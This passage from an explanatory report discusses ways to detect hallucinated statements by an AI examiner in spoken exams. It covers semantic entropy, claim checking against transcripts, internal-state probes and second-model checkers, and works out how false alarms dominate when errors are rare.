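The models in that test are now old, but the method's main weakness doesn't depend on their age. Farquhar says the method won't catch mistakes a model makes consistently (University of Oxford, 2024). If speech recognition turned "fifteen hours" into "fifty", all ten answers about the applicant's job would probably contain "fifty", and the entropy would be zero. The same would happen if the recogniser had transcribed a sentence nobody spoke during a silence.

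The method can also raise false alarms. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave a full date and another gave only the year. The software treated them as having different meanings, although all of them were right.

Follow-up questions make this problem much worse. After an applicant says she wants to learn the violin, an examiner could reasonably ask why she chose it, how she would find a teacher, or whether her neighbours would mind. If ten attempts produced ten different good questions, the entropy would be 2.30, its highest possible value, and the software would flag the turn even though nothing was wrong with it. But it would pass ten versions of the same question about a non-existent hospital job.

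Farquhar and colleagues met a similar difficulty with biographies by GPT-4. A regenerated sentence might cover the person's family one time and their profession the next. So they split each biography into factual claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of the model's new answers. A developer could do the same with an examiner's question by extracting its premise, "the applicant works in a hospital", and asking the model where she works. But searching the transcript is simpler when the premise is about the conversation.

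### Checking a reply against a text

Fan and colleagues checked claims more directly. Their software splits a reply into single claims, finds the source of each, reads the full text where necessary, and decides whether the source supports the claim. Its decisions matched people's in 87.9% of cases, while two people agreed with each other in 92.5%. The comparison covered only ten replies with about 120 claims. A method that used only search-result snippets matched people's decisions in 81.8% of cases.

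An exam provider could make hallucinations easier to detect by requiring the examiner to cite its evidence. Whenever it referred to something the candidate had said, it would have to send the software the turn number and her exact words in a message she wouldn't hear. The software could then use ordinary text comparison to check almost instantly whether those words appear in the transcript. If the examiner falsely claimed that the candidate had mentioned a hospital job, it would have no line to cite.

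This would catch invented quotations but not misreadings. If the applicant had said "my sister works in a hospital", the examiner could quote her correctly and still ask about the wrong person's job. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that misreadings could be more common than invented quotations, since their models attributed unsupported details to real sources far more often than they made up sources. The transcript may also be wrong, in which case a reply that matches it is still false.

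### Signals inside the model

Developers can also train a probe, like the one that screens for forbidden content in the previous section, to look for hallucinations. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had models write long factual answers. They then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each name, date and citation as supported or not. From about 25,000 labelled samples, they trained probes that give each word fragment a probability of being invented:

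p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at that point, w and b are weights that the probe learns, and σ is a function that maps the result to a number between 0 and 1.

On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, this simple probe had an AUC of 0.87. A stronger version, which also made small changes to the model, reached 0.90, while semantic entropy had an AUC of only 0.71 on the same answers. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports further gains from a more complex probe. A simple probe's main advantage in a spoken exam is speed, because it adds almost no computation and can stop a reply partway through.

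Obeso and colleagues still consider their probes too unreliable for high-stakes use. When set to flag 10% of correct names and dates, the best probes caught about 70% of the invented ones. The researchers also tried making the model say "I don't know" whenever a probe flagged something, but reducing false answers meaningfully this way meant losing about half of the correct ones. A model acting as examiner would lose less from such interruptions, because it could switch to a reviewed question.

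A more serious limitation is that these probes are designed to detect invented things, not false connections between real ones. A question about the applicant's supposed hospital job would give the probe nothing to detect, because hospitals and hospital jobs are real. The researchers didn't design it to catch statements that contradict supplied material, although they cite earlier work on probes for that purpose. A provider would need to train a probe on labelled exam conversations, including many in which an examiner misquotes a candidate.

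Companies that sell access to a model often keep its internal state private. An exam provider without that access could run the reply through a smaller open model and apply the probe to that model's internal state. Obeso and colleagues found that probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUC when used on another model's text, but running the extra model would take time and money.

### A second model as checker

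A provider could also have a second model check each reply for errors. To test their labelling method, Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into passages based on Wikipedia. Claude with web search found 729 of them, or 80.6%, but it also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged names, dates and other details.

A checker for an exam could do better, since it would compare one or two sentences with a short case study and transcript, without searching the web. If it also processed the audio, it might catch speech recognition errors.

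### Mostly false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 100,000 candidates take an exam with eight examiner turns, and 0.5% of those 800,000 turns contain errors. A detector that catches 90% of turns with errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones would catch 3,600 of the 4,000 turns with errors. It would also flag 39,800 of the 796,000 correct ones, so only about 8% of its warnings would be right.

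In general, if b is the share of turns that are bad, s the share of bad turns the detector catches and f the share of good turns it flags, the share of warnings that are right is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

If f, the chance of a false alarm on a faultless turn, is 5%, about a third of faultless eight-turn exams would get at least one false alarm. This estimate uses the first section's formula for at least one faulty turn, with f as the probability for each turn.

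| Detector | Bad turns caught | Good turns flagged | Warnings that are right | Faultless exams with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, flags 5% of good turns | 3,600 | 39,800 | 8.3% | 34% |
| Catches 70%, flags 10% (like the best probes of Obeso and colleagues) | 2,800 | 79,600 | 3.4% | 57% |
| Catches 80.6%, flags 15.8% (like Claude with web search) | 3,224 | 125,768 | 2.5% | 75% |
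| Catches 90%, flags 0.5% | 3,600 | 3,980 | 47% | 4% |

The two middle rows are rough illustrations, because Obeso and colleagues measured errors per name or date rather than per turn. The last row shows why a provider should focus on reducing false alarms. Cutting the first detector's false alarms to a tenth raises the share of its warnings that are correct from 8% to 47%, while catching every bad turn instead of 90% of them would barely change that share.

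False alarms, like faults, would probably cluster in some exams. A detector that reacts to unfamiliar names might repeatedly flag an examiner that correctly repeats the name of a candidate's village or a small local employer. Developers should compare false-alarm rates across groups of candidates as well as measure the average.

A slower second check can remove many false warnings after the exam. If it confirmed 90% of the correct warnings in the first example and dismissed 90% of the false ones, 3,240 correct and 3,980 false warnings would remain, so about 45% of those left would be correct. This works only if the two checks tend to make different mistakes.

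### What to do within a second

Semantic entropy is too slow for a spoken exam because it requires generating ten more answers and comparing them. If all ten differ, 45 pairs must be checked in both directions. Checking claims on the web is even slower, because one sentence can contain many claims that each need several searches. During the conversation, a provider is therefore mostly limited to a probe, a text comparison, or perhaps a small, fast checking model.

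If the alarm goes off before the examiner speaks, the software can replace the reply with a reviewed question. It can choose that question while the candidate is still talking, so the switch adds little delay. False alarms then do limited harm. In the first example, about 5% of turns would get a more generic follow-up than the model had planned, and the candidate probably wouldn't notice. The replacement still has to fit the conversation, since a question about finding a violin teacher makes no sense if the candidate has just said she has one.

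The provider can reduce the need for alarms by restricting the examiner to questions. "What would you do next?" can't be false, and "Could you tell me more about your job?" is safe as long as the candidate has mentioned a job. The developer could forbid statements of fact and require the examiner to support any premise about the candidate with a quotation from the candidate's answers. The examiner would then be less able to challenge a weak argument with a fact, which matters more in a university oral exam than in a language test.

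Some errors are detected only after the candidate has heard them. If she says "I never said that", the software can respond with a reviewed apology, ask her to repeat the point and give her extra time. Her objection is useful evidence that requires no extra work to collect, but a polite or nervous candidate may not object, so a lack of objections doesn't mean the examiner got everything right. Other candidates might object falsely to gain time, but the recording can be checked later to see whether an objection was justified.

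Marking the session for review causes no delay, but staff then have to spend time on false alarms. In the first example, roughly 32,000 faultless exams would get at least one warning, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take more than 5,000 hours. A provider could use a sensitive alarm to decide when to replace a question, and send an exam to a person only if the slower check also flags a problem or the candidate objected.
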